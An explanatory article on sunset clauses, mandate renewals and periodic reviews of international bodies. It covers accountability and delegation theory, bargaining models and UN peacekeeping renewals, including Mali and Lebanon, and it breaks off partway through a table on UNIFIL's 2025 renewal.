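# Mandate renewals, sunset clauses and periodic review of international bodies

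## What are mandate renewals, sunset clauses and periodic reviews?

States set up international bodies to do work that no government can do alone, such as inspecting factories in many countries or monitoring a ceasefire. A body's mandate is the text that gives it its tasks and powers. Some mandates have an end date, and the body stops work on that date unless its members vote to extend the mandate. That vote is a mandate renewal, and the provision that sets the date is a sunset clause. Other mandates are open-ended, though members may have promised periodic reviews, which examine the body's work on a schedule.

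Most UN peacekeeping missions have end dates. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, had an end date for three decades and then dropped it. Anyone designing an AI authority, a proposed international body with binding powers over the development of advanced AI, would also have to decide whether to give it an end date.

### Who grants a mandate

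The parties to a treaty can write a mandate into the treaty. The UN Security Council can create a mission by resolution. Ministers can also set a mandate in a shared declaration, as they have for the Financial Action Task Force.

UN officials use "mandate" more loosely. In the UN Secretary-General's *Mandate implementation review* (2025), a mandate is generally any request or directive for action in the UN Charter or in a resolution or decision of a UN organ. More than twenty intergovernmental bodies issue such mandates, and have done so in over 40,000 texts since 1946. The UN Secretariat's budget documents cite nearly 4,000 of these texts as current. Many mandates require little more than a report or a meeting. Expiry matters most for the larger ones, which create a body or give it power over others.

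### Why accountability is a problem

Voters can remove a government that misuses power, and a citizen can often take a national agency to court. Neither remedy works well against an international body, because voters do not elect its officials and most such bodies have immunity from national courts.

Grant and Keohane (2005) disagree. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, they say accountability exists where one party can hold another to a standard, find out how it behaved, and penalise it if it fell short. Members are therefore not holding a body to account if they vote on it without knowing what it did, or if they read a damning report and can do nothing about it. Grant and Keohane argue that, by this test, multilateral organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states, because states created them, fund them and can restrict what they do.

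They also distinguish accountability from checks and balances. A president's veto is a check because it stops an act before it takes effect. Impeachment is a form of accountability because it comes after the act, although the prospect of it may restrain an official in advance. A renewal vote is closer to impeachment, since members review the past term and decide whether to grant another.

An end date therefore supplies a severe consequence, but not the standard or the information. The standard has to come from the mandate or from benchmarks that members agree on, and somebody has to collect and report the information.

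Grant and Keohane describe two models of who should hold a body to account. Under delegation, it answers to those who gave it power, and under participation, to those whom its decisions affect. An election inside a democracy does both, but between states the two groups differ. Their example is the World Bank, where answering to the US Treasury Secretary is quite different from answering to poor people. A renewal clause follows the delegation model because it gives the vote to member states. The people whom a body polices or protects have a say only as far as their governments choose to speak for them.

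Those given delegated powers can be agents, who should do what their principals want, or trustees, such as judges, who should do their duty even when that annoys the people who appointed them. The difference matters especially for inspectors. An inspectorate that catches a member state cheating has done its duty as a trustee, but that state still has a vote when the inspectorate's mandate comes up for renewal.

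### The five choices in a clause

Drafters first have to set the length of the term. They can name a calendar date, as in the SALT II arms treaty of 1979, which was to run through 31 December 1985, or count a period from the day the treaty takes effect, as in the European Coal and Steel Community's fifty-year treaty. *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law* (Kouroutakis, 2022) collects these examples along with some that depend on an event, such as a customs convention that ends if it has had fewer than five parties for twelve consecutive months. Short terms give members frequent chances to judge a body but leave its staff little time to plan. For reviews, UN members now encourage a cycle of three to five years, under the UN General Assembly's resolution of 31 March 2026, *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations*.

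The default is what happens to a body if its members decide nothing. Under a sunset clause, the default is that the mandate ends. A duration clause can be mistaken for a sunset clause, but it guarantees a minimum life and ends nothing automatically. The Montreux Convention of 1936, which governs passage through the Turkish Straits, "shall remain in force for twenty years". Kouroutakis classes this as a duration clause, and the convention is still in force.

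The renewal threshold is the number of votes needed to continue a mandate, along with any veto power. In the Security Council, nine of the fifteen members must vote in favour and none of the five permanent members against. In a body that works by consensus, every member has a veto. If members are voting on whether to continue a body, a single veto can end it. A veto can also keep a measure in force when the measure continues unless members vote to stop it, which is called a reverse veto.

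An expiry date can apply to only part of a body or treaty. Kouroutakis distinguishes "entire" sunset clauses, which end a whole treaty, from "sectional" ones, which end only some provisions. Under sectional clauses in the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, some economic measures against Germany lasted five years while the rest of the treaty stayed in force. Members of an inspectorate could similarly set an expiry date for one intrusive power, such as entry without notice, but not for routine visits. They could also set one only for the funding, which would give them what Grant and Keohane call fiscal accountability, or limit the terms of the people in charge. For example, judges of the International Court of Justice, which has no end date, serve nine-year terms.

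The remaining choice is what kind of report members must have before they vote. UN diplomats argued over this in May 2026 while drafting model clauses. One draft clause required only that a review take place. Another, for a review at a set session, also required members to determine whether the mandate should continue. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) asked for the fuller version as the standard wording, so that each review would lead to a decision "to continue, modify, or retire the mandate". It also asked for an optional review against benchmarks. Benchmarks matter because without them a report can easily become a list of meetings held and documents issued. It also matters who writes the report, since a secretariat that assesses its own work has an obvious reason to judge it favourably.

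### One inspectorate, three clauses

Suppose thirty states create an inspectorate for chemical plants, which starts work on 1 January 2030. Any decision about its future takes a two-thirds majority, which is twenty votes if everyone votes. The founders could write its clause in any of these ways:

- **Expiry:** "The mandate ends on 31 December 2034 unless the members extend it by a two-thirds vote."
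- **Continuation:** "The mandate has no end date. The members may end it by a two-thirds vote."
- **Review:** "The mandate has no end date. Every five years the members shall review the inspectorate's work, and they may change its mandate by a two-thirds vote."

It is now December 2034. Seventeen members want to keep the inspectorate and thirteen want to close it. Neither side has twenty votes.

Under the expiry clause, the mandate lapses and the inspectors stop work on 31 December, even though a majority of members wanted them to stay. Under the continuation clause, they keep working in January, and would do so even if the majority of seventeen had wanted them gone. Under the review clause, the members meet but fail to agree, so the inspectorate continues with any faults the review found. The next review is scheduled for 2039.

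| Clause | Result of the 17–13 split | What eleven determined members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The inspectorate closes | Close it |
| Continuation | It carries on | Save it from closure |
| Review | It carries on unchanged | Save it from closure, and block any reform |

Eleven votes against are enough to block a decision, because they leave the other side with only nineteen. If the inspectorate worked by consensus, one vote against would be enough.

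Members facing an expiry date can put off the choice by agreeing to a technical rollover, a short extension of the unchanged mandate that gives them more time to negotiate. But in this example a rollover also needs twenty votes, so it passes only if at least three of the thirteen opponents would rather keep negotiating than see the inspectorate close.

The review clause has the same default as the continuation clause, but it also schedules a review. In many treaties this takes place at a review conference, where the parties meet at set intervals to examine how the treaty is working. Stronger wording, of the sort the European Union wanted, would oblige members to reach a decision at the end of a review, but it would not change what happens if they failed to reach one.

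Founders sometimes instead sign an interim agreement and undertake to replace it with a lasting one later. This commits them only to negotiate, so the interim arrangement can continue unless the text also sets an end date.

### The default at the United Nations

Most UN mandates resemble the continuation clause. The UN Secretary-General found that more than 85 per cent of active mandates contain no instructions on review or termination, though peacekeeping missions are among the exceptions. Even mandates with such instructions may be subject to "inertia", a tendency to renew them as a matter of course. If so, a mandate with an end date can work much like an open-ended one. The remedies proposed in 2025 included expiry clauses in new resolutions.

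Member states accepted about half of that idea. The UN General Assembly adopted its March 2026 resolution by 168 votes to 4, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia against, according to UN India's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). Members agreed to put review clauses in all new and renewed mandates, but to include "retirement" clauses, the UN's term for provisions that end a mandate, only "as appropriate". They also reaffirmed that a mandate stays valid until the UN has carried it out or it expires on its own terms, unless members decide otherwise. The review they ordered of existing mandates exempts those that create institutions, unless members agree to include them, so it largely leaves out the founding texts of UN bodies.

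The disagreement behind this compromise has continued. The United Nations' *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review* (2026), an automatic transcript of a meeting on 2 June 2026, records that the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, defended the rule that mandates last until implemented or expired. The bloc also wanted each mandate reviewed by the body that issued it. The European Union's delegate replied that members create mandates to achieve agreed objectives, "not to exist indefinitely". Human rights organisations had already asked, in ISHR's *UN80 WS2 Joint NGO Submission* (2026), for protection from "arbitrary or standardised sunset provisions". Their concern is reasonable, because a government under investigation could wait for the mandate to expire. The Secretary-General is due to give members a list of inactive, duplicative and completed mandates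 by the end of December 2026, and the working group has until 30 April 2027 to finish.

### The other "sunset clause"

The term "sunset clause" became popular in the United States in the 1970s, after the Watergate scandal, when the campaign group Common Cause promoted automatic expiry as a way to make government more accountable. Investment lawyers use the term for something with nearly the opposite effect. In an investment treaty, a "sunset" or "survival" clause extends the protection of existing investments after the treaty has ended (Letizia, 2022, *The EU Termination Agreement and Sunset Clauses*).

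The best-known example is in the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. Article 47(3), reproduced in Baldon Avocats' *Neutralisation of the ECT Sunset Clause* (2022), keeps the treaty in force for existing investments for 20 years after a state's withdrawal takes effect. The 2019 investment agreement between Australia and Hong Kong has a similar provision that lasts ten years.

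The shared name has some basis. Kouroutakis points out that most bilateral investment agreements contain two end dates, an early one for the states and future investors and a later one for investments already made. The later date is a sort of expiry, but its practical effect is what Kouroutakis calls entrenchment, because it binds governments that have already decided to leave. "Survival clause" is the clearer name, because the clause preserves obligations after the members have acted to end them, whereas a sunset clause ends a power if they do nothing.

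## How does an expiry date shift power between a body and its members?

In the chemical inspectorate example, the expiry clause let eleven of the thirty states close the body. Whether founders should give critics that power depends partly on how hard it is to correct an international body by other means.

### Why members struggle to correct a body

Political scientists often describe the members as a "principal" and the body as their "agent", terms they took from economics. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal can revoke. The agent's staff may make too little effort or steer policy towards their own preferences. Hawkins and colleagues call both "agency slack", and they count the resources that members spend on supervision as a further cost of delegating.

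Members accept these drawbacks because they need the work done. According to Pollack's *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam* (1999), governments delegate so that somebody will monitor whether they keep their promises, fill the gaps in their treaties, write complex or impartial rules, and decide which proposals come to a vote. This work gives staff knowledge that members lack. Inspectors, for example, have been inside factories that most of the diplomats supervising them have never visited. Members can set up oversight committees or wait for complaints, but monitoring is expensive and usually covers only a small part of what a body does.

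Even members who discover a problem may not be able to fix it. Pollack points out that punishing an agent generally takes a positive decision, so an agent can exploit disagreements among its principals. If overruling the staff takes unanimity, the staff can move far from what most members want as long as one member is content. In the European Union, which is Pollack's case, governments can sometimes overturn a European Commission decision by a qualified majority, but changing the Commission's mandate in the treaty requires every government to agree and every country to ratify. Pollack calls treaty change the "nuclear option" because it is very effective and very hard to use.

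Reform also faces more mundane obstacles. Bouwhuis (2014), in *Reform of International Organizations*, notes that foreign ministries rotate their staff, so the official who starts a reform is unlikely to be there to take the credit. Some governments prefer a weak body, since a strong one might criticise them. Closing a body is even harder than reforming it. Most founding treaties do not mention dissolution, and lawyers would normally expect it to need every member's consent, although the League of Nations dissolved itself with only 35 of its 45 members present. Members can cut a body's budget to nothing, but it still exists in law.

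### What the end date changes

Critics of a body with an open-ended mandate have to agree on what is wrong and how to fix it, then collect enough votes to pass the remedy. When a mandate is about to expire, the body's supporters have to build a coalition to renew it, and critics need only withhold their votes. The critics do not have to share a complaint. One state may think the body's inspectors are too harsh while another thinks they are too lax.

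An expiry date makes a sanction easier to apply without making it milder. *Regaining control of errant agents*, a comparison of the European Commission and the World Health Organization, attributes states' ability to regain control to the type of monitoring, the organisation's fragmentation and the credibility of the available sanctions. An expiry date mainly affects credibility, and only to a limited extent, because a body's staff know that members will hesitate to let it close if they badly need it.

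An end date may also make a body easier to create. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) examines legislatures in which each decision becomes the default for the next one. Drawing on earlier work by Dziuda and Loeper, it explains that the legislator with the deciding vote on adopting a measure is not the one with the deciding vote on repealing it. A legislator who expects to lose that influence is more reluctant to adopt the measure. By the same reasoning, a hesitant state should find it easier to sign up if its consent will matter again in five years.

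### The reversion point

The power to block a renewal is worth more to some members than to others. A model of local budgets in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) explains why. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a level of spending, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level set by law. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) calls this the "reversion point", the outcome that follows if there is no deal.

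A voter accepts a proposal if it is at least as good as the reversion point. The official, who by assumption wants as much money as possible, therefore proposes the largest budget that half the voters will accept. Suppose the median voter wants to spend 100, and all voters judge a budget only by its distance from their own ideal. If the reversion point is 80, the official can get 120, which is equally far from 100. If it is 40, the official can get 160, and if it is zero, 200. The official can thus get more when the reversion point is further below the median voter's ideal. Once the reversion point reaches 100, the official can get nothing above it.

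Oregon law gave many school districts a reversion point of zero or close to it, until a "safety net" that ran from 1987 to 1990 guaranteed them at least the previous year's nominal spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. School districts are very different from international bodies, but the case is useful because the law changed the fall-back and bargaining power changed with it.

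Under an expiry clause, the reversion point is closure. Suppose two states each hold a veto over an inspectorate that makes 100 inspections a year. The strict state wants 100 and the lenient state wants 40. Like the Oregon voters in the model, each state cares only about how far the number of inspections is from its ideal.

If the mandate is open-ended, the strict state vetoes any cut and the inspectors continue to make 100 inspections. If the mandate expires and the two states can't agree on a new one, there are no inspections. The lenient state wants 40 and prefers numbers closer to that, so it would rather have none than 100 and will accept at most 80. The strict state will accept almost anything above zero. The new mandate will therefore provide for 80 inspections if the strict state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and 40 if the lenient state does. The expiry date has cut the number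 of inspections by between 20 and 60, even though neither state's preferences have changed.

The result changes if the lenient state wants 60 inspections. It would then prefer an unchanged mandate to closure, so a threat to block renewal would be a bluff. It would accept as many as 120 inspections to keep the inspectorate open, and the strict state would accept 120 too. If the secretariat controls the draft, it can use the deadline to get a larger mandate than it had before.

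A US Senate bill of 1976 would have required Congress to reauthorise federal programmes at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that the threat of a zero budget could strengthen the agencies running programmes that a majority would never allow to end. This was most likely if the new reviews overwhelmed the committees that were supposed to conduct them. As a remedy, they proposed a fall-back budget above zero.

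How far the warning applies to international bodies depends on who writes the renewal text. In the model, only one party can propose a text, whereas states can often amend a draft. Pollack finds that a proposer has the most power where a majority can pass a text but amending it is difficult. If every member has a veto, the proposer must satisfy the member that would mind a lapse least. That member is best placed to demand concessions, and may well be a state the body has embarrassed.

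### Koremenos's model of finite treaties

States may also want an end date when they have no complaint about staff. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, developed the main theory of why in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). Her model assumes that states expect to gain from an agreement but do not know how the gains will be divided. They learn this from experience and can then renegotiate. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they should want a limited term. They should want one less if results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement ("noise"), because they then learn little from the results and have less reason to renegotiate.

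Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, adds that limited terms should be more common when states are more averse to risk, and less common when such terms are costly. A simplified example illustrates both predictions. Two states will share gains of 100 a year for twelve years, with one getting 70 and the other 30, but neither knows which share it will get. A permanent treaty would give the lucky state 840 and the unlucky one 360. If they instead sign for three years and then renegotiate to an equal split at a cost of 10 each, the lucky state gets 650 and the unlucky one 530.

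The average falls from 600 under the permanent treaty to 590 under the short one, so a state indifferent to risk would choose the permanent treaty. A cautious state would accept an average 10 lower to avoid the chance of ending with 360. If the annual split were 51 to 49, though, the unlucky state would get 588 from the permanent treaty and 587 from the short one, so renegotiation would not be worthwhile.

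The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos argues that a limited term resolved this otherwise intractable dispute. States changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one. She also thinks the United States would probably have refused an indefinite agreement, since it was departing from its free-market principles to keep Latin American economies stable during the Cold War.

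Her broader evidence comes from 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection. One team coded the problem each agreement addressed and another coded its provisions, so that knowing the end date would not affect judgements of how uncertain the states had been. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty about future conditions or about how cooperation would work. Most had a finite term. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book, reports finite terms in just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones. Agreements made under high uncertainty were also more likely to have a finite term, as the model predicts.

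This is good evidence about what states choose when they write treaties, but weaker evidence about international bodies. The average agreement in the sample creates no intergovernmental body. Bouwhuis reports that when states do create organisations, they mostly leave out any provision for dissolution. Koremenos (2009), *The Continent of International Law*, also counts agreements that extend themselves by default at the end of a term, and so continue if nobody acts. The pattern shows that states use finite terms where the theory predicts them, but not that those terms made cooperation last.

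Research on investment treaties gives some support to the idea that states learn and then renegotiate. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) argues that governments reopen these treaties after learning about the legal and political consequences of their commitments.

The model also implies that if founders are uncertain only at the start, one early expiry or an interim agreement, such as the one that launched the satellite organisation Intelsat, may be enough. Repeated expiry makes more sense where conditions keep changing, as they did for coffee, or where members want regular opportunities to discipline the staff.

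### How often would a body survive?

The more members that can veto a renewal, the less likely a body is to last, even if no member is especially hostile to it. Suppose five members can each veto a renewal, and each has a 5% chance of doing so at any vote, whatever the others do. The body has about a 77% chance of surviving one vote (0.95^5) and about a 28% chance of surviving five (0.95^25).

Now suppose that the mandate is open-ended and that all five members must agree to end it, so each holds a reverse veto. Suppose also that the members are far more hostile, each favouring closure with probability one half. The chance that all five agree in any one vote is 0.5^5, or about 3%, and the chance that they close the body within five separate votes is only about 15%. Under the expiry clause, the same odds would give the body about a 3% chance of surviving its first vote.

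These figures assume that each decision is independent of every other, and real governments are not like that. Allies vote together, and a state that was content last time is likely to be content again. Keeping each member's chance of blocking the first renewal at 5%, the results vary widely:

| How the five members behave | Survives one vote | Survives five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides separately, afresh each time | 77% | 28% |
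| Each decides separately, then never changes its mind | 77% | 77% |
| All decide together, afresh each time | 95% | 77% |
| All decide together, then never change their minds | 95% | 95% |

Assuming that veto holders decide independently can make a body look much more fragile than it is. The assumption can also hide a danger, because a veto holder's attitude depends on what the body has done. If inspectors have just caught one of the five cheating, and that member's chance of blocking rises from 5% to 50% while the others stay at 5%, the chance of renewal falls from 77% to about 41%.

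The calculation also leaves out bargaining. A government that threatens to block renewal may really want a smaller budget or fewer inspections, and the others may give way. Bodies would then lapse less often than the percentages imply, but a body could survive all five votes and have little left to do, which a count of renewals would not show.

### The costs of frequent renewal

Staff who may lose their jobs in a year have little reason to begin a five-year investigation and good reason to look for other work. Bouwhuis cites the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose president told the Security Council in 2012 that experienced staff were leaving in increasing numbers. That tribunal was winding down, so its closure was nearly certain. The effect is probably smaller where renewal is likely, but it probably still matters where renewal is in doubt every year.

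Negotiating each renewal also takes up diplomats' time and lets members reopen questions they had settled. Staff have to prepare for the renewal too, and Bouwhuis observes that people who work for an organisation, or benefit from it, already have an incentive to oversell what it does. A vote on its survival strengthens that incentive.

The most serious drawback of an expiry date is that it weakens the body's independence. Members sometimes delegate because nobody would believe their promises if they stayed in control. Alter, writing about international courts, cites Giandomenico Majone's argument that an agent who must follow a politician's directions cannot make that politician's commitments more credible. An inspectorate that needs the votes of the states it inspects has a similar difficulty. Even without being given orders, it can seek their support by choosing easier targets or softening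 its reports. Formal freedom to choose targets is not enough to prevent this. Hawkins and colleagues note that UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over where to look but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

The usual reply is to lengthen the terms, so that staff can plan, members negotiate less often, and inspectors spend more of their time far from a vote. Under the independent 5% assumption, a body renewed every year has about a 0.2% chance of surviving 25 years (25 votes). The chance rises to 28% with five-year terms (five votes) and 60% with ten-year terms (two votes).

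Part of that gain may be illusory, because more is at stake in a ten-year renewal than in a one-year renewal. Koremenos's 2009 paper summarises an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Long terms also weaken the control that an end date is meant to give members. Members who discover a serious fault in the second year of a ten-year mandate must either wait another eight years or find the votes to correct it.

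## How do UN peacekeeping renewals work, and do they hold missions to account?

Few international bodies have faced as many expiry dates as UN peacekeeping missions. The Security Council usually extends a mission's mandate by a year at a time, and it has kept extending the one in southern Lebanon since 1978. Peacekeeping is therefore a good test of whether expiry dates hold a body to account. Renewals produce regular reports and much bargaining, but Council members are often judging something other than the mission.

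### The month before a vote

The fullest account of the process is *Is Christmas Really Over?* (2019) by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation that follows the UN Security Council. As of the end of 2018, the Council regularly renewed 11 of its 14 peacekeeping missions, along with six mostly civilian "special political missions". The other three peacekeeping missions had no end date.

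A peacekeeping renewal starts with a report from the Secretary-General, who circulates it about 21 days before the mandate expires. The report matters most to the Council's ten elected members, many of which have few diplomats in the country concerned. About 15 days before expiry, the head of mission or another UN official presents it to the Council. In its resolutions, the Council used to endorse whatever the Secretary-General proposed, but it stopped doing so in the 1990s.

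Since 2017 the UN has also carried out independent strategic reviews of some missions, often with an outside leader and a "red team" of experts who challenge the reviewers' assumptions. These reviews could give members much of the information they need to judge a mission, but members have usually received only a summary and some of the recommendations. Security Council Report also found that governments had put pressure on UN officials over the findings of some reviews, and that the Secretary-General's reports often listed several options when only one was feasible.

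About 12 days before a mandate expires, Council members meet the countries that supply the mission's troops and police, which have an interest in the text because their personnel will have to carry it out. In the 1990s these meetings took place so close to the vote that they could hardly affect it. They now happen earlier, but critics say there is little real discussion and that the contributors' advice does not make it into the mandate. Some Council members reply that the contributors arrive unprepared. There is no set procedure for consulting the host government, which usually deals privately with whoever is writing the draft.

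The country that writes the draft resolution and runs the negotiations is called the penholder. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have informally divided most countries on the Council's agenda among themselves. France holds the pen on Lebanon, for example, and the United Kingdom on Libya. Penholders tend to know the country well, often through long historical ties, and pay for their own experts to visit the mission. Other members come to rely on their analysis and seldom take the initiative.

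Negotiations take ten days on average. Mid-ranking diplomats meet once or twice to go through the draft, then settle much of the rest by email or in private conversations. Ambassadors rarely join unless the talks are stuck. The penholder may then put the text under a "silence procedure", which treats it as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. When the Council votes, the renewal needs nine votes in favour and no veto.

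Few votes are close. Members work hard for unanimity because they want to send the warring parties a single message, so a unanimous vote can hide serious disagreement, as it did over Lebanon in 2025. Security Council Report counted only 15 mandate resolutions between 2010 and 2018 that passed without a unanimous vote, four of them in 2018. The narrowest vote, on Western Sahara in April 2016, had ten in favour, two against and three abstentions. Dissenting members often complained about how the penholder had handled the talks.

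### Short terms and technical rollovers

The Council normally renews missions for one year, but it has traditionally renewed its mission in Cyprus every six months. It later moved to six-month terms in Western Sahara and in Abyei, a territory that both Sudan and South Sudan claim, to press the parties to resume talks. In April 2005 it extended its mission in Côte d'Ivoire by a single month to push the parties towards a peace agreement.

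In these cases the Council was using the expiry date to put pressure on governments and armed groups, and it uses some benchmarks the same way. In November 2025 it extended the Abyei mission for a year by twelve votes, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining. According to Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the Council intended to base any further renewal on "demonstrable progress by Sudan and South Sudan". That standard applies to the two governments, so the peacekeepers could do everything well and still lose their mandate because Sudan had done nothing. If one of the governments would like them to leave, the threat of non-renewal may even reward it for making no progress.

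When members are not ready to decide, they can agree to a technical rollover. According to Security Council Report's *When Does the Security Council use "Technical Rollovers"?*, the Council has never defined the term, and some diplomats use it for any uncontroversial renewal. In September 2021, the Council used technical rollovers for two quite different reasons.

The Council deadlocked over renewing the UN's political mission in Libya. The United Kingdom had drafted a renewal, but members disagreed about the withdrawal of foreign fighters and about how to carry out the recommendations of a strategic review. Russia was the main objector. On 15 September the Council extended the mandate by two weeks. Members still had not settled the dispute at the end of the month, so they extended the mandate again, until 31 January 2022.

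After the Taliban seized power in Afghanistan in August 2021, it was unclear what a UN political mission could do under their rule. On 17 September the Security Council extended the mission's mandate for six months instead of the usual twelve. It asked the Secretary-General to brief it every other month and to send written recommendations on the mission's future by 31 January, about six weeks before the new expiry date. The deadline led members to request specific information and left them time to use it, which is what defenders of such deadlines hope for.

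The Council has also used rollovers to wait for a late assessment of the African Union's force in Somalia, to postpone cuts to its mission in Liberia during the Ebola epidemic, and to cope with Hurricane Sandy, which shut UN headquarters in 2012. But a permanent member can still veto a rollover, as Russia did over Georgia in 2009.

### How mandates accumulate tasks

The Council has more often used regular renewals to add tasks to a mission than to remove those it no longer needs or cannot do. In March 2018 António Guterres, then Secretary-General, compared overloaded mandates to Christmas trees, on which everyone hangs an ornament. He told the Council that "Christmas is over" and that its mission in South Sudan could not possibly carry out all 209 of its mandated tasks.

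Peacekeeping mandates accumulate extra tasks because Council members and the groups that lobby them press for their own issues, and because drafters copy standard wording from one mandate to the next. Seeking unanimity probably makes this worse, since accepting a colleague's paragraph is easier than arguing about it.

The best-known reform proposal came from the High-Level Independent Panel on Peace Operations, which Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed in 2014. José Ramos-Horta, a former president of Timor-Leste, led its 17 members. Its June 2015 report recommended giving a new mission its mandate in two stages. The Council would first set an overall political goal and a few priority tasks. Within six months, the Secretary-General would propose a plan for the next stage, tied to a small number of achievable benchmarks. In the meantime, staff on the ground would talk to the government,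 civil society and, as far as possible, the parties to the conflict.

Koremenos's model supports an early deadline like this one, because the Council knows least about a mission before anyone has deployed. The panel's plan also requires a report on what staff have learned.

The Council accepted the idea in principle but had little chance to apply it, since it set up no new peacekeeping operation between 2015 and early 2019. The nearest example is Colombia, where a UN mission created in 2016 verified the ceasefire and watched the FARC guerrillas lay down their arms. A second mission, created in 2017, took on the longer job of checking their return to civilian life and the security guarantees in the peace agreement. The sequence worked partly because the Colombian parties had asked for it. Elsewhere, human rights monitoring or other work that lacks a powerful sponsor might be left for the second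 stage and then never be funded.

The Council has found it easier to rank tasks than to cut them. By early 2019, eight of the 17 missions that it regularly renewed had mandates with some order of priority, but most of the old tasks remained as secondary ones. In November 2018, Côte d'Ivoire and the Netherlands tried to get agreement on general rules for writing mandates, but gave up for the time being after some permanent members resisted. Guterres repeated the call for realistic, prioritised mandates in his 2023 *New Agenda for Peace*, and UN members endorsed that call in the 2024 Pact for the Future.

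Accountability is also difficult because the Council does not control peacekeeping budgets, and members can hardly hold a mission to a standard they have declined to fund. The UN General Assembly's Fifth Committee sets the budgets each May and June, sometimes post by post. Governments that lose an argument in the Council can reopen it there with less publicity. Security Council Report describes Russia and China accepting wording on human rights and the protection of women in Council negotiations, then leading efforts to defund some of the related posts. In 2018 the committee gave the mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo $38.8 million less than the Secretary-General had requested. The mission's head, Leila Zerrougui, told the Council that its resources were shrinking while "its mandate remains the same".

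### Is there evidence about conduct in the field?

The research on renewals is mostly descriptive. The 2015 panel relied on wide consultation and its members' experience. The 2019 report draws on mandate texts, a table of votes, earlier panels and the complaints of diplomats. These accounts largely agree and are good evidence of how the Council behaves, but they do not measure whether peacekeepers patrol more, protect more people or commit fewer abuses as a renewal approaches.

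Measuring the effect of a yearly expiry date would be hard because almost every large mission has one, so researchers have little to compare them with. The three missions without one are two observer missions from the 1940s and the mission in Kosovo, none of which does the same job as a force of 10,000 troops in a civil war.

An expiry date seldom closes a mission quickly. Security Council Report's *The Security Council and UN Peace Operations* (2016) found that more than a third of the peacekeeping missions then running predated the end of the Cold War. Many of the conflicts had not ended either, so this need not mean that the Council was careless. But staff who have seen dozens of renewals have little reason to expect the next one to fail. The same report urged Council members to use their political influence throughout a mission, not just when its mandate comes up for renewal.

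### Mali: the host government ends a mission

The Security Council supervised its mission in Mali closely by UN standards. It had set up the mission in 2013, after armed groups seized the north of the country, and by March 2016 attacks had killed about 55 of the mission's peacekeepers. By 2019 the mandate ranked the mission's tasks and allowed secondary work only where it did not interfere with the priorities. The Council discussed the mission every quarter. An independent review had also proposed a pact making international assistance depend on progress against clear benchmarks, including on governance.

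Soldiers took power in Mali in 2020, tightened their hold in a second coup in 2021, and brought in fighters from the Russian mercenary company Wagner. On 29 June 2022, the Council renewed the mission for a year by thirteen votes, with Russia and China abstaining. The main dispute was over the mission's human rights mandate. Russia objected to it, and Mali's ambassador told the Council that his government would not let the mission's investigators move freely without its prior agreement.

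In May 2023 the UN human rights office reported, based on an investigation by the mission's human rights staff, that Malian troops and foreign military personnel had killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura. Mali's government rejected the findings. On 16 June its foreign minister, Abdoulaye Diop, asked the Council to withdraw the mission "without delay", saying that it had failed to deal with insecurity and had become part of the problem. On 30 June, the day the mandate was due to expire, the Council voted unanimously to end it and withdraw the peacekeepers by 31 December 2023.

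Diop's complaint had some basis, because insecurity had spread during the mission's ten years. But the timing suggests that the mission's reporting on the government's own forces also contributed to Mali's demand that it leave. Peacekeepers need the host government's cooperation for visas, flights, supplies and safety, which gives that government power over them independent of the Council. Mali had no vote on the Council in 2023, but it could end the mission by withdrawing its cooperation.

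The expiry date was a minor factor. Under an open-ended mandate, closing the mission would have required a Council vote, which a permanent member could have vetoed, but thousands of foreign troops could hardly have stayed against the government's wishes. Because of the date, however, Council members had to respond within two weeks.

### Lebanon: one permanent member ends a mission

In Lebanon, the host government wanted the peacekeepers to stay. The Council created the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) in 1978, after Israel invaded. In 2006, resolution 1701 called for an end to a war between Israel and Hezbollah, an Iran-backed Lebanese armed group, and enlarged UNIFIL's mandate. Since then, UNIFIL has monitored the Blue Line, a UN-drawn line that serves as a boundary between Israel and Lebanon, and supported the Lebanese army in the south.

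The mandate of the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) was due to expire on 31 August 2025. In June, Lebanon asked for another year, and in July the Secretary-General recommended one. The United States indicated that it wanted the mission closed within a year. None of the other fourteen Security Council members entered the negotiations seeking closure, according to Security Council Report's *UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL)* (2025), which follows the resolution through its successive drafts.

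| Text | When UNIFIL would stop | Conditions or review |
|---|---|---|
| First French draft, 15 August | No fixed date; mandate extended to 31 August 2026 | Withdrawal only once Lebanon's government controls all its territory and the parties reach a political arrangement |
| US demand | Withdrawal complete by 31 August 2026 | None |
| Revised French draft, 21 August | Withdrawal to begin by 31 August 2026, as an objective | The same conditions, plus a strategic review of what withdrawal would require |
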